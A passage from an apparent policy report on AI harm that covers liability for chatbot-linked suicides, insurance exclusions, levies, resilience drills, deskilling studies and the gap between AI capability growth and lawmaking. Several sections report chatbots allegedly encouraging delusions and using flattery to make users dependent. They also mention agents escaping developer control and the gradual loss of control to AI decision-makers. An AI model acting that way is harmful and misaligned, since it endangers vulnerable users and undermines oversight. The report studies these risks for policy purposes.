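| A medical tool misses an allergy and the patient becomes seriously ill | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
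| An agent destroys a family's photographs | Yes |
| A hiring tool discriminates against an applicant | No, though discrimination law may apply |
| Bad advice costs an investor money | No |
| Doctors lose skill, or the public loses trust in the courts | No |

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of the excluded claims easier. It would have covered claims under national law that a company or user was at fault, including some for discrimination, and let courts presume a link between the fault and what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would still have required an identifiable victim with a loss that national law recognised, so it would have done little about lost trust.

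### The American chatbot cases

The best-known American lawsuits are about deaths, where the loss is severe and the victim's conversations often survive as evidence. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the chatbot as a product, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says the ruling found that the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech, but the judge wrote only that she was not prepared to call them speech at that stage.

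The case never reached a jury. Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it. Tech Justice Law Project still listed the case as active on February 18, within that period. The court documents did not disclose the settlement's terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A secret settlement may compensate a family well, but other companies can't tell from it what a similar failure would cost them. No appeals court has ruled on whether a chatbot is a product.

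Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

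In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others. The other families had argued that a single proceeding would avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings, but the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) halted all 12 cases until the courts assigned a trial judge. In November, Hindustan Times still listed the Raines' case among the lawsuits against OpenAI. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

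If causation is hard to settle for one person with a full record of his conversations, it will be much harder to settle for a gradual change across millions of users. Even a single event can raise separate questions of causation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the claim over his death proceed alongside the state case over hers, partly because the chatbot might have caused one death without causing the other.

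Courts also have to decide what a chatbot company owes to people who never used its product. OpenAI has argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In the same month, it asked a Florida court to dismiss lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

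The lawsuits over social media are a closer parallel for slow harm, because the claimants blame years of use for damage to young people's health. A federal court in California combined such cases in 2022, and Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes thousands of claims, with the first trials due in 2026. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). So courts can hold companies liable for harm that built up through daily use, though appeals could still change the result. The first verdicts came about four years after the federal court combined its cases, which is twice as long as a full feedback cycle in Model 1.

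### Insurers and their exclusions

Governments could make AI developers insure themselves against the harm they cause, as many do with drivers. This would help with the judgment-proof problem because an insurer can often pay when its customer can't. But Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004) found that liability insurance tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful the companies are.

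In the medical chatbot example, an insurer that could check the developer's testing might charge $4 million with the better tests and $10 million without them. The developer would save $6 million in premiums by spending $3 million on the better tests. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge the same premium either way, so testing would save the developer nothing. A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money, but Shavell (2005) notes that this can keep out companies with few assets, including some whose work would do more good than harm.

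Some insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that covers almost any use of AI. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI failures. Insurers worry most that one fault in a popular model will produce thousands of claims at once, because they can't spread that loss across customers as they do losses from unrelated car accidents.

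An insurance exclusion makes it less likely that a small company's victims will be compensated, but its effect on deterrence is less clear. A rich developer without insurance has to pay for the harm itself, so it may become more careful, while a poor one can still go bankrupt and leave its victims uncompensated. If claims build up slowly, insurers may return once they know what to charge. They will have much less data for setting prices where harm is too diffuse to produce claims.

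### Funds, levies and public enforcement

Three alternatives avoid some of the proof that a private lawsuit requires:

| Measure | What someone must prove | Can it address harm that nobody can claim for? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund | That a person has a listed injury and was exposed to the product | No |
| Levy on AI companies | How much harm a product or type of use causes on average | Yes |
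| Public enforcement | That a company broke the law | Yes, if a law covers the conduct |

The American fund for vaccine injuries, which began in 1988, is an example of the first. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. If someone has a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the fund generally presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the person doesn't need to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The list now includes a blocked bowel soon after a rotavirus vaccine, the side effect that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. An AI fund could work similarly for well-defined injuries, but writing the list would first require enough evidence that AI causes them.

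A fund deters carelessness only if careless companies pay more into it. Suppose one AI tool causes an average of $20 of harm per user each year, another causes $5, and both have the same number of users. A levy of $12.50 per user on both would cover the harm but give neither company a reason to reduce it. Levies of $20 and $5 would reward each company for reducing harm, as long as the government kept measuring the harm and adjusting the rates. The government could spend the money on harm that no court compensates, such as lost skills. But to set the rates, it must know how much harm each tool causes, which is hardest to measure when harm is diffuse.

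Public enforcement doesn't require a victim with a large loss. If a law sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, 10,000 misleading messages could cost a company $50 million even if each recipient lost only a few dollars. On October 14, 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Their complaints also mention harm to critical thinking and the use of flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An individual would struggle to claim for a slight loss of critical thinking, so these lawsuits are among the few legal actions so far that address slow, diffuse harm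 from AI.

These lawsuits also have weaknesses. Elected officials decide whether to sue and when to settle. Florida had already brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may reach different conclusions. The central claim is that OpenAI misled people about safety, so a company that openly warned users that its chatbot might weaken their critical thinking would have much less to fear, even if the chatbot weakened it just as much.

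## What makes institutions able to absorb AI harm and recover?

Regulation and liability give companies reasons to prevent harm, but some harm will happen anyway. If a hospital loses its AI systems for a week, its resilience determines whether it postpones a few appointments or turns ambulances away. Resilience is especially important for accumulative risk, because a society that can still cope with ordinary shocks may avoid collapse. Institutions that recover well also keep slow damage from building up, as the higher healing rate does in Model 2.

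### Five parts that can be built and checked

An official can't easily budget for "resilience" or inspect it. It helps to divide it into five things that an institution can build, shown here for a hospital that uses AI to read scans:

| Part | What the hospital needs | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Enough staff to cope when work slows down | Compare current staff with the number needed without AI |
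| Independent fallbacks | Another way to read scans that doesn't rely on the same network or supplier | Trace what each system depends on |
| Rehearsed response | Staff who know who decides, whom to call and what to do first | Run an unannounced drill |
| Retained human skill | Radiologists who can still read scans unaided | Test them without AI |
| Ability to withdraw the AI system | Records in a usable format, a contract that allows it and someone with the authority to act | Switch the system off for a day |

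Spare capacity is the easiest part to cut, because it looks like waste in a normal year. Suppose a hospital's ten radiologists read 1,000 scans a day with AI but could read only 600 without it. If the AI fails for a week, 2,800 scans pile up. With 14 radiologists the backlog would be 1,120, but the hospital would have to pay four people it doesn't usually need.

Fallbacks can also be less independent than they look. If an AI system and its backup each have a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. If half of each system's failures come from a shared cloud provider, both fail a little over 5% of the time.

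Ireland's public health service had to use several of these parts at once in May 2021, when criminals encrypted its computer systems and demanded a ransom. The service shut down its whole network and hospitals went back to pen and paper. This was a workable fallback because Ireland had no national electronic patient record, so many staff still worked partly on paper. The service was lucky that the criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, but full recovery still took about four months. A later review by the consultancy PwC criticised the lack of a tested plan for an attack on this scale.

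### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes AI harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and this leads to a wider impact. Much of the policy on advanced AI tries to change which capabilities exist and who can get them. Adaptation means taking both as given and acting on the later steps. A society can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or riskier to attempt, defend itself so that fewer of them succeed, and remedy the effects of those that do.

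Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and steal a company's secrets. Fraud against a hospital works similarly. Suppose a criminal clones the finance director's voice from a public video, phones the payments office and says a supplier has changed its bank account. The call is the harmful use, and the initial harm occurs when the office sends money to the criminal. If the unpaid supplier then stops delivering dialysis equipment, the impact is that patients miss treatment.

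| Type of measure | What the hospital does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Takes payment staff's contact details off its website and reports every attempt to the police | 200 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year |
| Defend | Calls the supplier back on a number already on file and requires a second person's approval | 5% succeed | 1% succeed |
| Remedy | Asks the bank to freeze the money at once and keeps a reserve of cash and supplies | $400,000 lost each time | $200,000 lost each time |
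| Expected loss per year | | $4 million | $200,000 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how moderate improvements at different steps multiply. None of the three measures cuts the loss by more than a factor of five, but together they cut it by a factor of 20. If better AI then made attempts ten times as common, the hospital would lose $2 million a year, half its original loss. Criminals would also look for ways around the new checks, so the hospital would have to keep updating them.

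The framework is harder to apply to slow harm. When radiologists gradually lose skill, nobody is attacking the hospital, and there may be no identifiable initial harm. Avoidance might mean keeping AI out of part of their training, defence might mean regular practice without it, and remedy might mean retraining. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, but they don't claim that any particular measure would work.

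### Resilience or restriction?

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan give it a larger role in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan defended their recommendation in a May 2026 reply to Thompson. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both the essay and the reply.

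Bernardi and colleagues object that such limits rely on a single chokepoint, and they argue this partly by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments can partly control these weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but even that has taken decades of inspections and diplomacy. AI needs no equivalent material, the methods for building it are widely known, and it gets cheaper to reproduce. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

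Kapoor and Narayanan add that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. On common benchmarks, the gap is 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. To maintain its restrictions, a government would therefore have to keep extending them, perhaps by licensing each new model or limiting where researchers can work.

Defences, by contrast, help regardless of where the threat comes from. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the customer learned the sequence from a chatbot or a textbook. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to software tools that for years have found security flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained most because they had fuller access to their own systems.

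They accept some milder restrictions, such as testing before release, because these can give defenders time to prepare. How much a few months' delay helps depends on the defender. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a hospital may need more than a year to find the money for new equipment, install it and train its staff.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the main weakness in their proposal, which is that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments and help them respond. They write of the United States that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They think this helps explain the appeal of restrictions, which a president can impose on a few companies without waiting for anyone else. They propose improving ordinary government, which would have many other benefits but may take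 longer than the AI threats allow.

Critics can also reply that attackers may benefit first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this happened in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm. Their own theory gives a reason to expect it again. They argue that AI spreads slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and they note that an attacker doesn't have to do this. A hospital defending itself does have to make those changes, so attackers may be able to use AI before it can.

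Another objection is that people can't recover from some harms. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to *AI as Normal Technology*, considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that a single case could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%. Stopping 99% of attempts would be excellent against fraud, where a hospital can survive one loss, but terrible against a pathogen that could kill most people. Screening DNA orders still helps because it happens before anyone is infected, but recovery plans may be of little use.

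The response also disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. Electricity and computers helped people to think and work, whereas AI could take over the thinking itself, which would be a fundamental change even if it happened slowly. If that is right, resilience would be harder to maintain, because fallbacks need people who can run them, and an economy that had automated nearly all cognitive work would have few left. Yet the response accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience could still hold, since defences are useful whether or not AI is a normal technology.

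The choice between restriction and resilience depends mostly on whether people could recover from the harm. Restriction is easier to justify when a single failure could be irreversible, even if the restriction only works for a few months. Resilience is the better choice for fraud, unreliable decisions and most other everyday harms, because society can survive individual failures and learn from them.

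### Can a small advantage in resilience add up?

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could also make a country or company richer, which would give governments and firms a selfish reason to pay for it. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow studied systems such as nuclear plants, where parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. For example, one fault might start a fire while another disables the alarm. If the parts are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow quickly and nobody can isolate the failure, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices. A university can have equally complicated problems but usually has enough slack to absorb them.

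Jackson expects AI agents to make accidents of this kind more common, because companies are adding fast, unpredictable software to systems that are already complex. He describes four possible futures, in which the cost of AI accidents ranges from much less than the benefits of AI to much more. He then compares the country or company that gets advanced AI first with one that gets it later but has 5% lower accident costs.

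He presents the comparison as a notional graph without figures, but simple numbers show how it works. In the table, AI brings each of them 100 units of benefit a year, and the runner-up starts five years late:

| Jackson's scenario | Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
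| Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 16 years |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |
| Significant net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, but both lose |

A 5% advantage is thus nearly worthless when accidents cost little, and decisive when their cost is close to the benefit of AI. According to RAND's summary, such advantages could "compound", but with constant yearly costs they only grow by the same amount each year. They would compound if the runner-up invested its savings in further improvements, though the leader could also invest what it earned during its head start.

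The result depends on several other assumptions. Jackson assumes both countries get the same benefits and neither learns to reduce its costs over time. The calculation also treats resilience as free. In the "small net benefit" case, the runner-up saves 4.5 units a year, so it gains nothing if its spare staff and backup systems cost that much. Jackson also sets aside who within a country gets the benefits and who bears the costs. A country could benefit on average while its hospitals and courts got worse.

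Institutions also have less selfish reason to invest in resilience when accidents spread between them. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after the September 11, 2001, attacks that companies would hesitate to protect themselves because a less careful firm in the same network could still bring them down. A bank's excellent backup system helps it little if the payment network fails. Resilience is most useful to an institution that can isolate itself from others' failures, for example by limiting how many orders an outside AI agent can place in an hour.

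### Can people take the work back?

Staff can switch off an AI system in seconds, but this helps only if they can then do its work. The best-known evidence that they might lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths. They compared examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after:

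| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the tool and searched less carefully without it.

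However, the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection. This suggests that the patients or working conditions differed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences. They also didn't test whether detection recovered once doctors stopped using the tool, which is the most important question for reversibility.

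If the loss of skill was real, it would cast doubt on the common remedy of having staff practise regularly without AI, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Such practice would also reduce detection. If AI raised the detection rate from 28% to 33%, doing one examination in ten without it would lower the overall rate by half a percentage point. That reduction might be acceptable to keep a fallback, but nobody knows whether one in ten would be enough.

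Skills also fade at different rates. In 2014 the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Even pilots who rarely practised could still control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A drill that tests only whether staff can carry out the basic procedure could therefore miss the more serious loss.

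New staff may never learn the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study covered only a few lessons, but it suggests that a tool's design can preserve skill. Hospitals and schools could ask for such designs when they buy AI tools.

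Withdrawing AI also depends on someone having the authority to shut it down. Jackson points out that firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but perhaps no one has clear authority to cut power to a data centre running an AI agent that is disrupting a city's water supply. Many customers share one data centre, so officials might also be unable to tell which system to stop. He recommends settling both questions in advance, and keeping manual ways to run essential infrastructure even if they are slower and cost more.

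### How prepared are governments?

Preparation for AI harm has begun but is still limited. An international group of AI researchers that met in Singapore in May 2026 made societal resilience one of four main areas of safety research, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It also judged that companies and governments could have prevented many recent incidents by using existing methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

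Crisis coordination is probably the biggest gap. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and offer little guidance on how companies, cloud providers, hospitals and governments should coordinate when prevention fails. One of its examples is psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable groups after long use of AI models. Existing policies contain no explicit trigger or plan for responding to it.

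He explains the gap by noting that a company bears the whole cost of slowing its work or keeping an emergency team on standby, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. The same could happen with accumulative risk, because no one knows at what point it becomes dangerous.

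Other fields have partly solved the coordination problem. American agencies each lead on one type of infrastructure, countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps.

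Suppose a popular medical AI model starts giving dangerous advice. The developer might plan to switch it off everywhere at once, while 300 hospitals plan to keep using it until their backups are ready. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave patients without care. A registry of such plans could expose the conflict beforehand. It couldn't ensure that organisations followed their plans, so Mengesha suggests financial bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

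Governments also need to decide what counts as an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends that the federal government write contingency plans, hold regular exercises with AI companies and review each incident. These are ordinary emergency measures, but they are new for AI because the work is still at an early stage.

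They would also help more with sudden harm than with slow harm, because slow harm has no obvious day on which to declare an emergency. For slow harm, a government would need plans for rebuilding, such as how to train enough radiologists if hospitals had to give up an AI tool, and a measurable threshold for when to start them.

### How to measure resilience before it is needed

A country could wait for a crisis to find out how resilient it is, but by then it would be too late to improve. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to estimate it in advance from three groups of indicators:

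- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers what is available immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and cybersecurity staff.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce the risk or help society adjust to it, such as training programmes and security standards.

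Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data and identified some plausible weaknesses, including its medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But they had no baseline for how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources only ranked countries against each other, so a country could score well because the others were worse. Some data were old, and the trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, which are mostly sudden dangers. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies and AI agents.

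Nobody knows how to weight the indicators either. Suppose one country scores 9 out of 10 for coping and 3 for adaptation, while another scores 5 and 8. The second country leads by 6.5 to 6 on a simple average, but the first leads by 7 to 6 if coping counts double.

The COVID-19 pandemic gives reason for caution about preparedness scores. The Global Health Security Index, which the Australian trial used for biological risks, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for preparedness in 2019, yet both then suffered heavy losses. A later analysis that adjusted for countries' age structure and unreported deaths found lower excess mortality in countries with higher scores, so the index had some value. But it could not show whether a government would use the capacity it had.

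Drills test directly whether an institution can cope without its AI tools. A hospital could switch off an AI tool without warning and record how long staff took to change over, how many mistakes they made and how large the backlog grew. To protect patients, the tool could keep running where only a supervisor could see its output, and the supervisor could step in if staff missed something serious. Repeating the drill each year would show whether the fallback was getting weaker, which an inventory of backup equipment can't show.

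But drills take time to provide strong evidence. If a hospital passes ten in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 straight passes it could still be nearly 10%, and 30 monthly drills would take two and a half years.

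## Can these measures work if AI changes faster than institutions?

A hospital that ran monthly drills for two and a half years would probably end with a different AI tool than it started with, and the early drills would then be poor evidence about the new tool. Laws and lawsuits can take even longer. If AI changes enough while legislators debate a rule, the rule may not fit the systems in use when it takes effect.

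### How much AI improves during one law

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted, rates each task by how long people took, and finds the task length at which a model fails half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the version of the chart that METR replaced in November. The table applies both rates to three real delays.

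| Process | Start | End | Length | Doublings, one every 89 days | Doublings, one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI | Proposed April 21, 2021 | Due to take practical effect December 2, 2027 | 79 months | 27.1 | 19.8 |
| California's duty to report critical AI incidents | First bill February 7, 2024 | In force January 1, 2026 | 23 months | 7.8 | 5.7 |
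| Getty Images' British lawsuit against Stability AI | Filed January 2023 | Judgment November 4, 2025 | 34 months | 11.5 | 8.4 |

The last two columns describe a delay of the same length starting today. AI improved more slowly in 2021, so these columns don't show how much it improved while the EU was legislating.

Lawmaking accounted for only half of the European delay. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, then gave companies two years to prepare, and the Digital Omnibus added 16 months. California was quicker, even though Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, and legislators had to start again with SB 53. Getty's case is an imperfect guide to injury claims because the photo agency sued the maker of an image generator over copyright and trademarks. But few AI injury claims have reached a judgment, and Megan Garcia's claim against Character.AI was settled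 after about 15 months.

If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow from one hour when a Californian senator introduced a bill to about 50 hours when the duty began. The trend shouldn't be extrapolated over a delay as long as the European one, for which the same calculation would give 940,000 hours, or about 470 years of full-time work.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a measure of test results. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less robust, since one kind of systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

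However, progress on tests may not carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares test-based estimates with records from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The test-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure, a gap of about five doublings. At four months per doubling, that gap would give institutions about 20 months, slightly less than California needed. Naam also argues that progress on real work is slower, so the gap keeps widening.

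OpenAI's own data are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. Even at that rate, it would double more than three times in California's 23 months.

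### Firms adopt AI much more slowly

The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. The share of firms with employees that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that rate, adoption doubles about every 21 months, so it would double about once during California's cycle, while capability would double nearly six times. In the latest survey, which covers the two weeks to November 1, the share was 25.0%.

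A count of firms can understate how far AI has spread, because large firms adopt it sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, but this figure apparently comes from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

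A yes-or-no question also can't measure how much work a firm hands over to AI. Measured at list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose by 62% between September and October. The Census survey would have recorded OpenAI in both months as a firm that uses AI.

Firms' plans give better warning. In surveys from December to May, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use from June to early November was slightly higher, at 20.6% to 25.0%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. Officials may therefore get about six months' notice of how many firms will use AI, but not of what they will use it for.

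### Which pace matters for which harm

| Harm | What mainly sets the pace | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its developer's control, or a criminal uses a model to plan an attack | Capability | One developer or one criminal is enough |
| Doctors lose skill, or employees lose their part in decisions | Adoption by employers, and how much work they hand over | Each workplace has to change its routines |
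| Conversations with chatbots change people's habits and beliefs | Use by individuals | People can start without a budget or an employer's approval |
| A tool already in use starts making new mistakes | Software updates | A supplier can change every customer's tool at once |

An institution with a two-year feedback cycle is far too slow to respond to an escaping agent. When the risk is lost skills, the institution gets about one round of learning each time the number of firms using AI doubles, which is workable but leaves little slack. A delay like the European one would be too long even for lost skills. If adoption kept rising by 0.7 percentage points a month, it would go from 25% to about 80% of firms before the duty began.

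Slow adoption also protects a workplace mainly until it first adopts AI. Once a hospital has bought an AI tool, the supplier can replace the model behind it overnight, so later improvements and faults can arrive as fast as AI capabilities advance.

### A slow danger can end suddenly

Accumulative risk would end in a quick collapse, so a long record of small harms may make people feel safer than they are. In Model 2, an office that counted only each year's new damage would report no change until the total crossed the danger line in year 16.

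Quiet years are weak evidence of safety, just as shuttle flights that survived foam strikes were. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that damage is building towards a collapse. They expect few serious incidents in 80% of years if damage is building, and in 90% of years if it isn't. Five quiet years in a row should lower their estimate only to about 12%.

Some researchers now think a sudden disaster could come soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who described the slow "whimper" in 2019 and now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls an overthrow by May an outlier view, and reports that most people in AI safety think such extreme risks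 are more likely a few years away.

Officials can reduce the false comfort by measuring the total damage as well as each year's addition, for example by testing what staff can still do without AI. They might also look for signs that a system is close to a tipping point. In one experiment, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a Michigan lake and detected unusual fluctuations more than a year before its food web settled into a new state. Nobody has shown that similar signs precede a collapse in courts or schools.

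Powers authorised in advance would help if the warning came late. California took 600 days to enact SB 53, counting the time spent on its failed predecessor, while SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a critical incident. If officials already had the shutdown power that Newsom's panel proposed, they would need time only to learn of the danger, decide, and defend the order in court. However, a government could misuse this power against a company it disliked, and the power would do nothing about the erosion that came before it was triggered.

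### Visible crises can crowd out slow harm

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments will neglect slow harm even when they understand it. This theoretical workshop paper is about a world in which AI with broadly human-level abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) already helps allocate public resources.

Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make short, emotional crises look more urgent than structural problems, so officials move money and staff to the crises. Each crisis takes analysts and funds away from prevention, until the government has nobody left who could forecast a slow danger. In this account, AI systems then make more of the decisions, following values that people gave them decades earlier, and nobody has the expertise to contest the results.

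Much depends on whether prevention recovers between crises. Suppose an office of 100 people loses 20% of its staff in each emergency. If it then grows by 10% before the next one, it has 53 people after five rounds of loss and regrowth. If it grows by 25%, it returns to 100 each time. Sahoo expects recovery to fail because rebuilding must compete for money with crisis response and with AI systems that look more efficient. That is plausible, but he supports it with a simulation rather than evidence from any real government.

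In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, combined with minimum levels of attention for high-impact problems, delay this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo counts that as failure because the outcome is the same. But at California's pace, the government could pass five laws in ten extra years, if it were still able to pass them.

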